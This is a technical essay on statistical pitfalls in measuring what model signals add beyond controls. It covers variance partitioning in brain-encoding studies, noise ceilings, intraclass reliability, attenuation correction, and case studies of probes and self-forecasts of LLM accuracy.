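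The one-construct formulas can reproduce the three $R^2$ values, the unique parts and the common part, to the reported rounding. They do so if a single construct explains 0.043 of the variance in brain activity, and LLaMA2-7B's features measure it with a reliability of 0.90 and SCRIBE's with 0.66. So these figures alone can't show that LLaMA2-7B and SCRIBE each carry information the other lacks, even though the one-construct model isn't plausible, since nobody thinks that either set of features measures only one thing.

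Kolling and Toneva tested each part against random permutations that broke the link between predictions and recordings. SCRIBE's unique part passed in every region and was positive in all seven participants, which they interpret as "a consistent rather than noisy contribution". This is evidence against chance, but a false unique part caused by an imperfect control would also be consistent and pass the same test.

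They also removed individual SCRIBE properties to see which ones mattered. Removing the top 20 together reduced the common part by 27%, but the reductions from removing each one separately added up to only 17%. When one property is missing, correlated properties supply some of the same information, so a small unique part is weak evidence that a property is unimportant.

*SCRIBE* (2026) also compares SCRIBE with QAEmb, a rival set of interpretable features, after controlling for syntactic features. SCRIBE had a larger unique part in three of four language regions and a smaller part in common with syntax in two. Greater reliability could explain the larger unique part, but in the one-construct example it would also have increased the common part. The two results together are therefore somewhat better evidence that SCRIBE is less syntactic than the unique part alone would be.

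Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used brain recordings from three people viewing 8,740 images of 720 kinds of object. They compared LLaMA3-70B's representations of the objects with 66 dimensions derived from 4.1 million human judgments of which of three objects was the odd one out. In higher visual areas, much of the variance the two explained was shared. The human-derived dimensions explained more unique variance in early visual areas, which fits separate evidence that the model's representations were worst at capturing colour.

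Xu and colleagues checked their partition with a second method. They regressed one representation out of both the brain responses and the other representation, then predicted the residual responses from the residual representation. The results were similar, which suggests that the findings don't depend on one fitting procedure. But with ordinary least squares, the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem implies that both methods would measure the same thing on different scales. Both subtract the same imperfect representation, so their agreement doesn't show that the subtraction was complete.

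Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Brain Encoding Models for Multi-Modal Stimuli*, relied on residuals more directly. They removed the features of video-only or speech-only models from those of models trained on several kinds of input, and the remainder still predicted activity in visual and language regions. They conclude that the brain processes information beyond what the single-input models capture. That is true of the models they tested, but a better video model might have captured some of that information.

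### A common part is not a common cause

A common part means only that two predictors can substitute for each other in predicting the outcome. They might measure the same construct, one might influence the other, or they might be correlated in the material the researchers happened to use.

Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, predicted brain activity from two sets of features of a podcast. LLaMA's hidden states represented its words, and features from Whisper, a speech recognition model, represented its sound. The common part was the largest in about 65% of the predictable voxels. The researchers interpret this as support for the idea that the brain integrates sound and meaning. But Whisper's features also carry information about which words people are saying, so the two sets would overlap even in a voxel that responded only to meaning. An earlier study with simpler sound features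 found a larger role for meaning alone, and Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of features.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) suggests that a common part of 28% "likely reflects semantic-syntactic interactions". An interaction means that one variable's effect depends on another's value. But a common part can appear in a regression without any interaction, because the predictors correlate.

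Other studies are more careful. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, found that interpretable features could account for over 95% of what the earliest layers of speech models explained, and over 75% even in the latest layers. They stress that this doesn't show that a speech model computes those features, or that the brain represents them in the same form. They suggest testing this by changing parts of the model and measuring the effect on its predictions. In *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual*, several sets of features again shared the largest part of the explained variance. The paper therefore acknowledges that this analysis couldn't rule out a role for low-level features such as sound, and then compares the sets in pairs.

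### What noise ceilings correct

Brain recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model couldn't predict them exactly. The best score it could get is called the noise ceiling. Researchers usually estimate it by presenting the same stimulus several times and measuring how much of the response repeats. Some brain areas have noisier recordings than others, so dividing each area's score by its ceiling makes the areas easier to compare.

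Dividing by the noise ceiling corrects only for noise in the outcome. Suppose half the variance in $Y$ is noise unrelated to the predictors. Every $R^2$, and every part of the split, is then half what it would be without the noise. In the one-construct example with $c = 0.6$, the probe's unique part becomes 0.06, the other signal's unique part 0.01 and the shared part 0.14. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.5 restores 0.12, 0.02 and 0.27, but both unique parts should be zero. The correction has doubled the probe's false unique part and left its share of the explained variance at 29%.

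*Local learning is all you need* (2026) applies such a correction when measuring what the decoder half of an artificial vision network explains in the brain beyond the encoder half. Such networks often produce exactly the same activations each time for a given image, so the activations may have no random noise. But they can still be incomplete measures of the visual properties that matter to the brain, and a ceiling for the recordings doesn't correct for that.

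The ceiling depends on how researchers estimate it. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), no participant saw the same stimulus twice, so the ceiling had to come from agreement between participants. This method counts real differences between people as noise. Han and colleagues had ten responses to the same story, but some voxels still scored above their estimated ceiling. To prevent this, they raised every ceiling below 0.25 to 0.25.

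### Errors from fitting the models

The formulas assume each regression finds the best possible weights. With thousands of features and limited data, researchers use ridge regression, which shrinks the weights to reduce overfitting, and calculate $R^2$ on held-out data. The joint model can then do worse than a model that uses only one of its feature sets.

Suppose the joint model in the one-construct example overfits and its $R^2$ is only 0.38 instead of 0.41, while the single-signal models still reach 0.39 and 0.29. Token confidence's unique part becomes −0.01, and the common part rises to 0.30, more than the 0.29 that token confidence explains alone. Any loss in the joint model's $R^2$ lowers both unique parts and raises the common part by the same amount.

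Errors in the model fitted to the control features alone can also distort these estimates. If ridge regression shrinks those features' weights too much, $R^2(Z)$ will be too low and the focal signal's unique part too high. A single penalty for all features may suit one set much better than another, so Shimizu and colleagues used banded ridge regression, which gives each set its own penalty. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* reuses the penalties from the joint model in all the smaller models, then corrects the $R^2$ values for biases that could otherwise produce nonsensical values for the parts.

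On held-out data, $R^2$ falls below zero when the predictions are worse than guessing the average. If token confidence alone has an $R^2$ of −0.02, subtracting it adds 0.02 to the probe's unique part. Shimizu and colleagues set negative values to zero, a common choice in this field. This avoids uninterpretable values but biases averages upwards. If a useless predictor scores 0.01 in half the voxels and −0.01 in the rest, setting the negative scores to zero raises its average from 0 to 0.005.

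Some researchers deliberately bias their results in the other direction, or at least check which way the bias goes. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) notes that suppression probably inflated the unique parts of the models it compared with its own. Those parts were already very small, so correcting them would have strengthened the conclusion that the other models added little.

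Finally, taking the square root of each part can make small parts look large. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* reports square roots so that readers can compare each part with a correlation. On that scale, the parts in the one-construct example are 0.35, 0.15 and 0.52, which no longer add up to the joint model's 0.64. The probe's false unique part looks more than half as large as the joint model's score, but it is 29% of the explained variance.

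## How can evaluators measure how noisy a model signal is?

The size of a false contribution depends heavily on the reliability of the control signal, and a regression table doesn't include that reliability. Evaluators have to estimate it by measuring the signal on the same questions more than once. This is easier with language models than with people, because a fresh session has no memory of earlier ones. The difficult part is deciding what to change between measurements.

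### What counts as a repeat

A repeat measurement should change whatever the evaluator regards as noise and keep everything else the same. For a probe, the evaluator could train a new one from a different random seed. For a signal based on sampled answers, they could draw new samples, and for a multiple-choice test, they could reword the instructions or reorder the options.

Repeating a prompt and rewording it measure different kinds of noise. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test–retest reliability, measured by running the same prompt again, from parallel-forms reliability, measured by running prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning. Parallel forms take more work because, as Jo and Wilson point out, a benchmark usually contains just one hand-written phrasing of each question, out of the many that people might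 naturally use.

If the units are models rather than questions, a repeat is the same model's score on fresh questions of the same kind. A fine-tuned copy of a model is neither a repeat nor an independent unit. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and warns that many are variants of a few base models, so treating them as independent makes results look more precise than they are.

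Evaluators should not average over changes that alter the question being asked. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) proposes a rule for identifying these changes before looking at the data. If the reported result specifies a setting, as "two-shot accuracy" specifies the number of solved examples in the prompt, evaluators should analyse each value of that setting separately. If the result doesn't specify the setting and its values are interchangeable, as with option order, they should average over it. When in doubt, they should keep the values separate, since doing so unnecessarily only reduces statistical power.

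Li and Ni tested 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 11 of them on three other benchmarks. They used four wordings and four option orders, with either no solved examples or two. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without examples but lost by 16.6 points with two. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen2-1.5B a 6.4-point lead and hides the reversal. Of 270 pairs of models, 16 reversed in this way, and averaging still produced a single winner in 15 of them.

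All but one of the reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, and that model's drop on ARC-Easy disappeared when Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns of a chat. The reversals are therefore partly due to one prompt format. This supports the rule, because averaging over settings would also have hidden the formatting problem.

### The intraclass correlation

The usual estimate of reliability from repeats is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It compares how much questions differ from each other with how much repeats of the same question differ. Suppose we measure token confidence twice on three questions, on an arbitrary scale:

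| Question | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

With $N$ questions and $K$ runs, the mean square within questions, MSW, is the sum of squared distances from each question's own mean, divided by $N(K-1)$. Every value here is 1 away from its question's mean, so MSW is $6/3 = 2$. The mean square between questions, MSB, is $K$ times the sum of squared distances of the question means from the overall mean, divided by $N-1$. The overall mean is 4, so MSB is $2 \times (4+1+1)/2 = 6$. The reliability of a single run is then

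$$\rho_1 = \frac{\text{MSB} - \text{MSW}}{\text{MSB} + (K-1)\,\text{MSW}} = \frac{6-2}{6+2} = 0.5.$$

Averaging $K$ runs divides the noise variance by $K$ and leaves the true-score variance unchanged. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\rho_1}{1+(K-1)\rho_1}.$$

To raise a reliability of 0.5 to 0.8, we need four runs, because $4 \times 0.5/(1 + 3 \times 0.5) = 0.8$. Reaching 0.9 would take nine runs, and reaching 0.98 would take 49. In an earlier example, token confidence needed a reliability of 0.98 to remove nine tenths of the confounding.

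Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, applied the ICC to repeated runs of AI agents. Across models, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning, and from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a test of multi-step tasks. To reach an ICC of 0.8 on GAIA, an evaluator would need two runs per task for a model that starts at 0.77 and ten for one that starts at 0.30.

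The reliability has to match the signal the evaluator used. If a regression controls for token confidence from one run, the relevant figure is $\rho_1$, even if the evaluator ran the model ten times to estimate it. Estimating it doesn't take many runs when there are plenty of questions. Li and Ni calculate that, with 1,000 units and a true reliability of 0.5, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.024 with two runs and 0.013 with ten.

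A new wording may also shift the scores of all questions by the same amount. The formula above counts this shift as noise, but it does no harm in a regression where every question had the same wording, because the intercept absorbs it. A "crossed" version of the ICC separates such shifts from the noise that matters. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven language models from different companies rate 1,946 corporate earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment. On average, differences between calls that the models agreed on made up 34% of the variance, constant differences between models 33%, and the remainder 32%. One model's ratings therefore have a reliability of about 0.34 if we count the constant differences as noise, and about 0.52 if we leave them out.

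Reliability also depends on how much the true scores vary across questions. If the noise variance is 1, reliability is 0.8 when the true scores have a variance of 4, but only 0.5 when they have a variance of 1. An evaluator who estimates reliability on a broad benchmark and then controls for the same signal within one topic will overestimate how well the control works. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which pooling several tasks without first subtracting each task's average can push the ICC above its value in every task.

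Evaluators without repeated measurements can sometimes still find a minimum for a signal's reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't correlate above about 0.63, the square root of 0.40, even with a perfectly measured outcome. By the same rule, a signal that correlates at 0.7 with something whose errors are independent of its own must have a reliability of at least 0.49, the square of 0.7.

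### Stable averages can hide unstable items

Evaluators often report that a result barely changes when they repeat the analysis, but that result is usually an average over many questions. *SpanUQ* (2026), for example, used five random seeds to retrain a probe that detects uncertain passages. For each language model, the standard deviation of the probe's AUROC across seeds was at most 0.017. The probe's overall accuracy is therefore stable, but two probes with the same AUROC can still give quite different scores to the same passage.

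Li and Ni treated a model's right or wrong answer as a measure of how hard the question is for that model. With one combination of wording, option order and number of examples, this measure had a reliability of at most 0.65 on ARC-Easy for every model, and at most 0.62 on the other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 0.65, even though its overall accuracy varied by just 1.1 percentage points across all 32 combinations. Averaging over the 32 combinations raised the reliability to at least 0.85 on ARC-Easy for every model that scored above chance. For two models that were close to guessing, it rose only from 0.04 to about 0.55, because their answers contained little information about difficulty.

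These figures pool prompts with and without examples, which should be separate under Li and Ni's own rule, so some of the apparent noise is a real difference between settings. This matters most for the Llama models. But for most models, the figures are low enough to concern anyone who controls for difficulty using a single graded answer per question.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found a similar gap when changing only the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together) or the numerical precision. Two to nine times as many of a probe's verdicts changed as the change in its accuracy suggested, because changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the accuracy figure.

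### Correcting a correlation for noise

Once evaluators have the reliabilities of two signals, they can estimate how strongly the signals would correlate without noise. The textbook correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

$$\text{corrected correlation} = \frac{r_{XY}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability of } X \times \text{reliability of } Y}}.$$

Correcting for attenuation raises an observed correlation of 0.3 between signals with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.47. The formula works if we know the reliabilities, but evaluators have to estimate them.

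Li and Ni tried the correction on two scores for how hard an image is to learn. EL2N is the size of a network's prediction error early in training, and dynamic uncertainty is how much the probability the network assigns to the right label fluctuates during training. They used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. They averaged each score over two training seeds, then correlated the two scores within each class of about 500 training images. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the largest was about 24,000.

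The cause is division by numbers close to zero. Suppose the true correlation is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.2, so we observe a correlation of 0.08. If we estimate one reliability correctly but the other comes out 0.19 too high, the corrected correlation is 0.29, a moderate error. If it comes out 0.19 too low, at 0.01, the corrected correlation is 1.79. Errors of 0.19 in a reliability estimate are ordinary with 50 units and three repeats. A reliability estimate can also be negative, and the formula may then have no real solution.

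Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error is infinite even with separate seeds for the correlation and the reliabilities, and even if we consider only cases where both estimated reliabilities are positive. The problem comes from reliability estimates near zero. An estimate between 0.005 and 0.01 is half as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.02, but the squared correction is twice as large. The same pattern continues towards zero, so each of infinitely many ranges adds about the same amount to the average. In practice the danger disappears as the number of units grows, because reliability estimates near zero become extremely rare unless the true reliability is zero. Cutting impossible correlations back to 1 or −1 keeps the error finite but leaves many estimates at those extremes.

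Li and Ni propose a rule that corrects only when the data support it:

1. Estimate the reliability of each signal from its repeats, if possible using different runs from those that gave the observed correlation.
2. Test whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero, by checking whether MSB/MSW exceeds a threshold from the F distribution. If either signal fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say that the correction was declined.
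3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability. If the noise gets much larger or smaller as the score rises, calculate a second bound by resampling the units and take the larger of the two.
4. If the observed correlation used a different number of runs, convert the bounds with the Spearman–Brown formula.
5. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut the result back to 1 or −1 if it goes beyond them.

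The correction is deliberately cautious because it divides by upper bounds on the reliabilities. With 50 units, three repeats and both reliabilities estimated at 0.5, the bounds are about 0.64. The correction then raises an observed correlation of 0.3 to 0.47, while the textbook formula would raise it to 0.6. With 50 units and three repeats, the correction can never multiply a correlation by more than 2.12.

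In simulations with a true correlation of 0.4, reliabilities of 0.2 and 50 units, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time, and its mean squared error was 0.12, the same as with no correction. With 500 units, it reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.048. The rule is therefore useful for evaluators with hundreds or thousands of questions, but those comparing a dozen models with similarly noisy scores will probably just get their original correlation back. The rule is also too conservative when the true correlation is high. At a true correlation of 0.8 with 50 units, its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for a method that used simulations to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities.

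The correction also assumes that the two signals have independent errors. On CIFAR-100, the errors of the two difficulty scores correlated at +0.28 when both came from the same training run. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.7, an error correlation of 0.3 inflated the estimate by 0.15. Li and Ni avoided this inflation by taking EL2N from one seed, dynamic uncertainty from another and the reliabilities from two more. Across all 50,000 training images, their rule then raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.88. When both scores came from the same seeds, it gave 0.94.

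Evaluators can check a probe and token confidence for the same problem. For each question, they subtract each signal's average over all runs from its value in each run, then correlate the two sets of differences. This detects only errors that change between runs. It also doesn't fix a regression with several noisy predictors, which requires correcting the whole model.

### Reliable signals that measure the wrong thing

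Repeated measurements reveal only the errors that change between them. Suppose token confidence has a variance of 10 across questions. How easy the questions are for the model accounts for 5 of this, the wording of the prompt for 2, and random sampling for 1. The remaining 2 come from lasting features of the questions that are unrelated to easiness, such as how many equally good ways there are to phrase the answer. If we rerun the same prompts, only the sampling part changes, so we will report a reliability of 0.9. If we also change the wording, we will report 0.7. But the squared correlation with easiness, which determines how well the control works, is only 0.5.

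In the earlier example where the probe and token confidence both measured easiness, a control with a reliability of 0.9 left a false partial correlation of 0.16. With a reliability of 0.5, the false correlation would be 0.47. An evaluator who relied on the rerun's figure of 0.9 would therefore expect about a third of the actual error.

When a model always picks its most probable next token, rerunning it can reproduce token confidence exactly, depending on the hardware settings. Khatri found that with a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs, and 25% of the outputs differed by the twentieth token. None of the outputs differed with a 32-bit format.

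Token confidence can be a poor measure of uncertainty or difficulty even when it is exactly reproducible. The choice among equally good wordings affects it, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that the length of the answer does too.

In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured how closely model signals track problem difficulty. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of a group of language models that got it wrong, excluding the model whose signals they were testing. On two sets of 500 competition mathematics problems, difficulty had rank correlations of only 0.26 and 0.24 with token entropy, which is related to token confidence and measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Difficulty correlated more strongly, at 0.56 and 0.53, with how often the model changed its answer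 when they reworded the problem. Among problems that the model had solved, the correlations for token entropy fell to 0.13 and 0.15, compared with 0.55 and 0.42 for the rewording measure.

The square of 0.26 is about 0.07, which is worse than the weakest control in the earlier table, so controlling for token entropy would remove almost none of the confounding from difficulty. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because a difficulty score based on seven or eight models is noisy too. Token entropy may also measure difficulty for the model itself better than difficulty for other models.

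Evaluators therefore have to specify whether they mean difficulty for models or for humans. Bao and colleagues' scores correlated at only 0.35 and 0.54 with human-derived difficulty ratings. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) also found weak correlations between difficulty for models and most human-based measures.

Nobody can observe a construct directly, so most evidence about validity comes from comparing measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard test, which is that measures of the same construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than with measures of other constructs.

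Stated confidence did badly on the first part of this test. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five models for their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. They had decided in advance to require correlations of at least 0.60, but the three they found were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The numerical ratings were nearly useless because 87% of them were 90 or higher, and in about a quarter of those cases the model chose to pass when it had the option.

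Stated confidence was also almost unrelated to a probe and to the agreement among sampled answers (pooled correlation of 0.09). The latter two measures agreed moderately with each other, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Ghosh and colleagues had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would agree.

A low correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is causing it. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found that token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variance in stated confidence. But the seven models gave ratings at the top of the scale 92% of the time, so there was very little variance for any signal to explain. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested another model on classification tasks and found a positive correlation between the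 two measures in 15 of 16 settings.

High agreement between measures can also mislead if they are built in similar ways. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the seven models' sentiment ratings correlated at 0.85 on average, but their combined rating correlated at only about 0.3 with an established measure that counts positive and negative words. The correlations alone don't show whether the word counts measure sentiment poorly or the models share errors because they learned from similar text.

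A measure that is likely to have different errors would help to decide between them. For this reason, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings of the models' behaviour as its main standard and ratings by language models only as a secondary one. Human ratings are also noisy, so the researchers estimated their reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's ratings into random halves.

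## Do probes and self-reports carry information beyond simpler signals?

The same regression can provide stronger evidence in one study than in another, depending on how well the control variable captures what it is meant to measure. Four recent cases show how large the difference can be.

| Focal signal | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on the start of a model's reasoning | Token confidence, then features of the question | Whether the answer is correct |
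| A probe on physics problems | A second probe, trained to predict correctness | Whether irrelevant details change the model's confidence |
| A model's forecast of its accuracy on a type of task | Other models' average accuracy on that type | The model's actual accuracy |
| Whether a report and the behaviour it describes come from the same model | How similar two models are | How closely the report matches the behaviour |

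### A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning

Kirin's earlier test, in which hidden states added 0.095 to the AUROC, had a flaw that better controls could not fix. The probe's input was each answer up to the line that announces the final choice, but the conclusion often appears earlier. In one set of questions, 56% of the usable answers stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could therefore succeed by checking an answer that was already in its input, without having to forecast it.

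Kirin designed a stricter test on the same kind of logic question, using Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times on every token. The probe now read only the question and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, and Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion by that point. The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence over the same tokens, a gain of 0.243 (95% interval 0.129 to 0.365).

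Token confidence is a very poor control here because it hardly predicts success. Difficulty clearly matters, since required proof depth and prompt length together reached an AUROC of 0.686. If token confidence is related to success only through the difficulty that these two features capture, the two AUROCs imply that it shares less than 1% of its variance with that difficulty. The exact figure is uncertain because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong. Controlling for token confidence would then leave nearly all the confounding in place, so the gain of 0.243 is little evidence of what the probe adds beyond difficulty.

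Kirin's first method of combining the signals made this worse. It compressed 24,576 hidden-state dimensions and a handful of control features into a few components, and in an early data set the control features kept only 0.011% of the weight. The "combined" probe was therefore practically the same as the probe on hidden states alone. Kirin found and fixed this problem. With the fix, and with proof depth and prompt length in the baseline, the gain fell to 0.073, with an interval that included zero.

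Kirin had run those checks after seeing the first result, so Kirin then fixed the analysis in advance and ran it on a new set of 1,164 harder questions. The baseline now included six question features: prompt length, proof depth, which option was correct, and the numbers of variables, facts and rules.

| Baseline | AUROC of baseline | AUROC with hidden states added | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
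| Token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| The same, plus the hidden state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

The first row still uses the old way of combining signals, so the better controls don't account for all of the drop from 0.153 to 0.053. Kirin calls the second row unresolved. Whether that row's interval includes zero depends on how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions for cross-validation. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random tie orders.

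The six question features have no random error, but they do not fully measure how hard a question is for this model. The remaining bias is therefore probably upward, and the true gain beyond difficulty may be smaller than 0.05. The hidden state at the end of the prompt may contain information about difficulty that the features miss, and adding it (third row) hardly changed the gain, which is some evidence that the bias is small. But adding it also improved the baseline only slightly, so it may not have captured much of the missing difficulty.

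The most convincing evidence comes from a comparison that doesn't require measuring difficulty. Kirin paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question and checked which one the probe scored higher. Both answers in a pair share the same question difficulty, including any part of it that nobody has measured. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for a baseline of token confidence and question features. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe's figure was 71%. On this task and model, the probe therefore measures something besides difficulty.

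It is less clear what the probe does measure. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer committed to a conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, which is close to guessing. It may mostly detect early commitment to a conclusion, and answers that commit early are more often wrong. Kirin ran this check after the main result, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

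The hidden states may not be necessary either. A simple classifier based on the words and letter sequences in the same text ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, slightly more than the probe. DeBERTa, a language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read that text, ranked 72% correctly. On the first set of questions, the probe beat DeBERTa at ranking such pairs by about 10 percentage points, but Kirin treats that comparison as descriptive. There is good evidence that the first 48 tokens contain information about whether a particular answer will be right, but much weaker evidence that the hidden states contain such information that the visible text lacks.

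The same-question result may not generalize. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, and on a related version of the model it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both intervals include chance (50%) as well as a modest real effect. The probe also has limited practical value if the evaluator can wait for finished answers. Kirin used a baseline that combined the question features with the length, confidence and mutual agreement of four finished answers. Adding the early probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold. The probe's advantage is that its score is available before the answers are finished.

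### Subtracting one probe from another

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) studied whether irrelevant details affect a model's confidence in its answers to physics problems. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a moving object and also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the right answer whichever floor area the problem stated, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by almost two thirds when the area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

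Mishra and colleagues built 155 families of four problems that differed only in such a detail, and used algebra software to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the probability of the correct answer by at least 39%. Half of the 140 families they labelled were sensitive for Qwen. A probe applied to Qwen's hidden states before the model started to answer identified the sensitive families with an AUROC of 0.760.

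Sensitive families tend to be hard, so the probe might only be detecting difficulty. To test this, Mishra and colleagues trained a second probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then subtracted the part of the first probe's score that the second probe explained. The AUROC fell only to 0.738 (interval 0.650 to 0.819). They concluded that the first probe detects something beyond whether the model will answer correctly.

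This conclusion depends on how well the second probe measures difficulty, and Mishra and colleagues do not report how accurately it predicts correctness. They do report that it predicts *sensitivity* with an AUROC of 0.766, about as well as the probe they trained for that purpose. Subtracting such a good predictor of sensitivity may have made so little difference because the two probes detect different properties that both correlate with sensitivity, or because they are two noisy measures of the same property.

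We can check whether the second explanation fits the numbers. Suppose both probes measure only difficulty, their errors are independent, and difficulty correlates at 0.7 with sensitivity. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the first probe's AUROC of 0.760 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45 with the sensitivity label, which implies a reliability of 0.41. The second probe's reported correlation with the label is 0.35 in size, which implies a reliability of 0.24, but its AUROC of 0.766 would imply 0.43. Subtracting the second probe from the first should then leave an AUROC of 0.70 if the second probe's reliability is 0.24, or 0.66 if it is 0.43, even though the first probe measures only difficulty.

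The observed 0.738 is higher than both, which is weak evidence for a separate property. But both lie inside the reported interval, so the subtraction cannot rule out that the probes measure the same thing. The bias is probably upward, because a noisy correctness probe leaves some difficulty in the residual. It could also be downward if the two probes share errors, which is possible since both read the hidden states of one model on the same problems.

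Sensitivity is different from correctness. Some families are sensitive even though the model answers all four versions correctly, and one of the most sensitive is a torque problem that the model always gets wrong. A probe could therefore detect sensitivity separately from correctness, but it is unclear whether this one does. It may instead respond to the type of problem. In 71% of cases, a held-out family shared a template cluster with families in the training data. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number nearly equalled the answer, such as 6.9 beside 6.928, but the probe also gave high scores to similar problems without a near match. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the probe tracks the template better than the numbers.

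A probe trained on some areas of physics and tested on others had an AUROC of 0.750, only slightly above the 0.734 average from the same analysis on shuffled labels. So there is no good evidence yet that the probe works in an area of physics it was not trained on.

Mishra and colleagues are more careful about the predictive claim. They trained a classifier on token entropy, which an evaluator can compute without access to the model's hidden states, and it reached an AUROC of 0.727. When they scored this classifier and the probe on the same resampled families, the difference was 0.033, with an interval from −0.074 to 0.141. They call the two statistically indistinguishable and recommend comparing any probe with the simplest baseline that might explain its accuracy. Adding hidden states to a baseline of nine simpler features raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for that increase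 also included zero, though only just.

Their evidence about the mechanism doesn't depend on the correctness probe. In 20 strongly sensitive families, disabling four of the model's attention heads (components that move information between tokens) removed nearly all the sensitivity, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

### Forecasts of one's own accuracy

A language model that can predict which tasks it is bad at could decline them before trying. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether models that answer questions about images can make such predictions. For each of 11 types of task, such as counting objects, they gave the model a description and two example questions, then asked how many of 100 new questions it would answer correctly. They compared these forecasts with the model's actual accuracy.

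A model's forecasts can match its actual accuracy without any self-knowledge, because some types of task are hard for every model. Kim and Moon therefore calculated the partial correlation between each model's forecasts and its accuracies, controlling for the average accuracy of the other models. A positive value means the model forecasts higher accuracy where it is unusually good compared with other models. The average over 26 open models was +0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to +0.28.

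Kim and Moon residualized instead of simply subtracting the other models' average from both variables, because subtracting the same average from both creates a false correlation. They calculated that with subtraction, a forecast with the same value for every type of task, which contains no information about the types, would score +0.18 for one model and +0.34 for another. With residualizing, it scores zero.

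This study has an unusually good control. Kim and Moon found that 44% of the variance in accuracy came from differences between types of task, 36% from differences in overall ability between models, and 20% from strengths and weaknesses particular to each model. Averaging over 26 other models cancels most of the model-specific variance. If the models' particular strengths and weaknesses are independent, the average has a reliability of about 0.98 as a measure of shared difficulty. The true reliability is probably somewhat lower because models from the same developer resemble each other, but the average is still a far better measure than token confidence from a single run.

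Kim and Moon also tested a placebo signal that cannot carry the claimed information. They replaced each model's forecasts with forecasts that other models had made about themselves, then repeated the calculation. These forecasts can reflect shared beliefs, such as that reading text is easy, but they aren't based on any knowledge of the model whose accuracy they are now used to predict. If the control had missed some of the shared difficulty and forecasts generally followed it, the placebo would also have scored above zero, but it scored −0.01.

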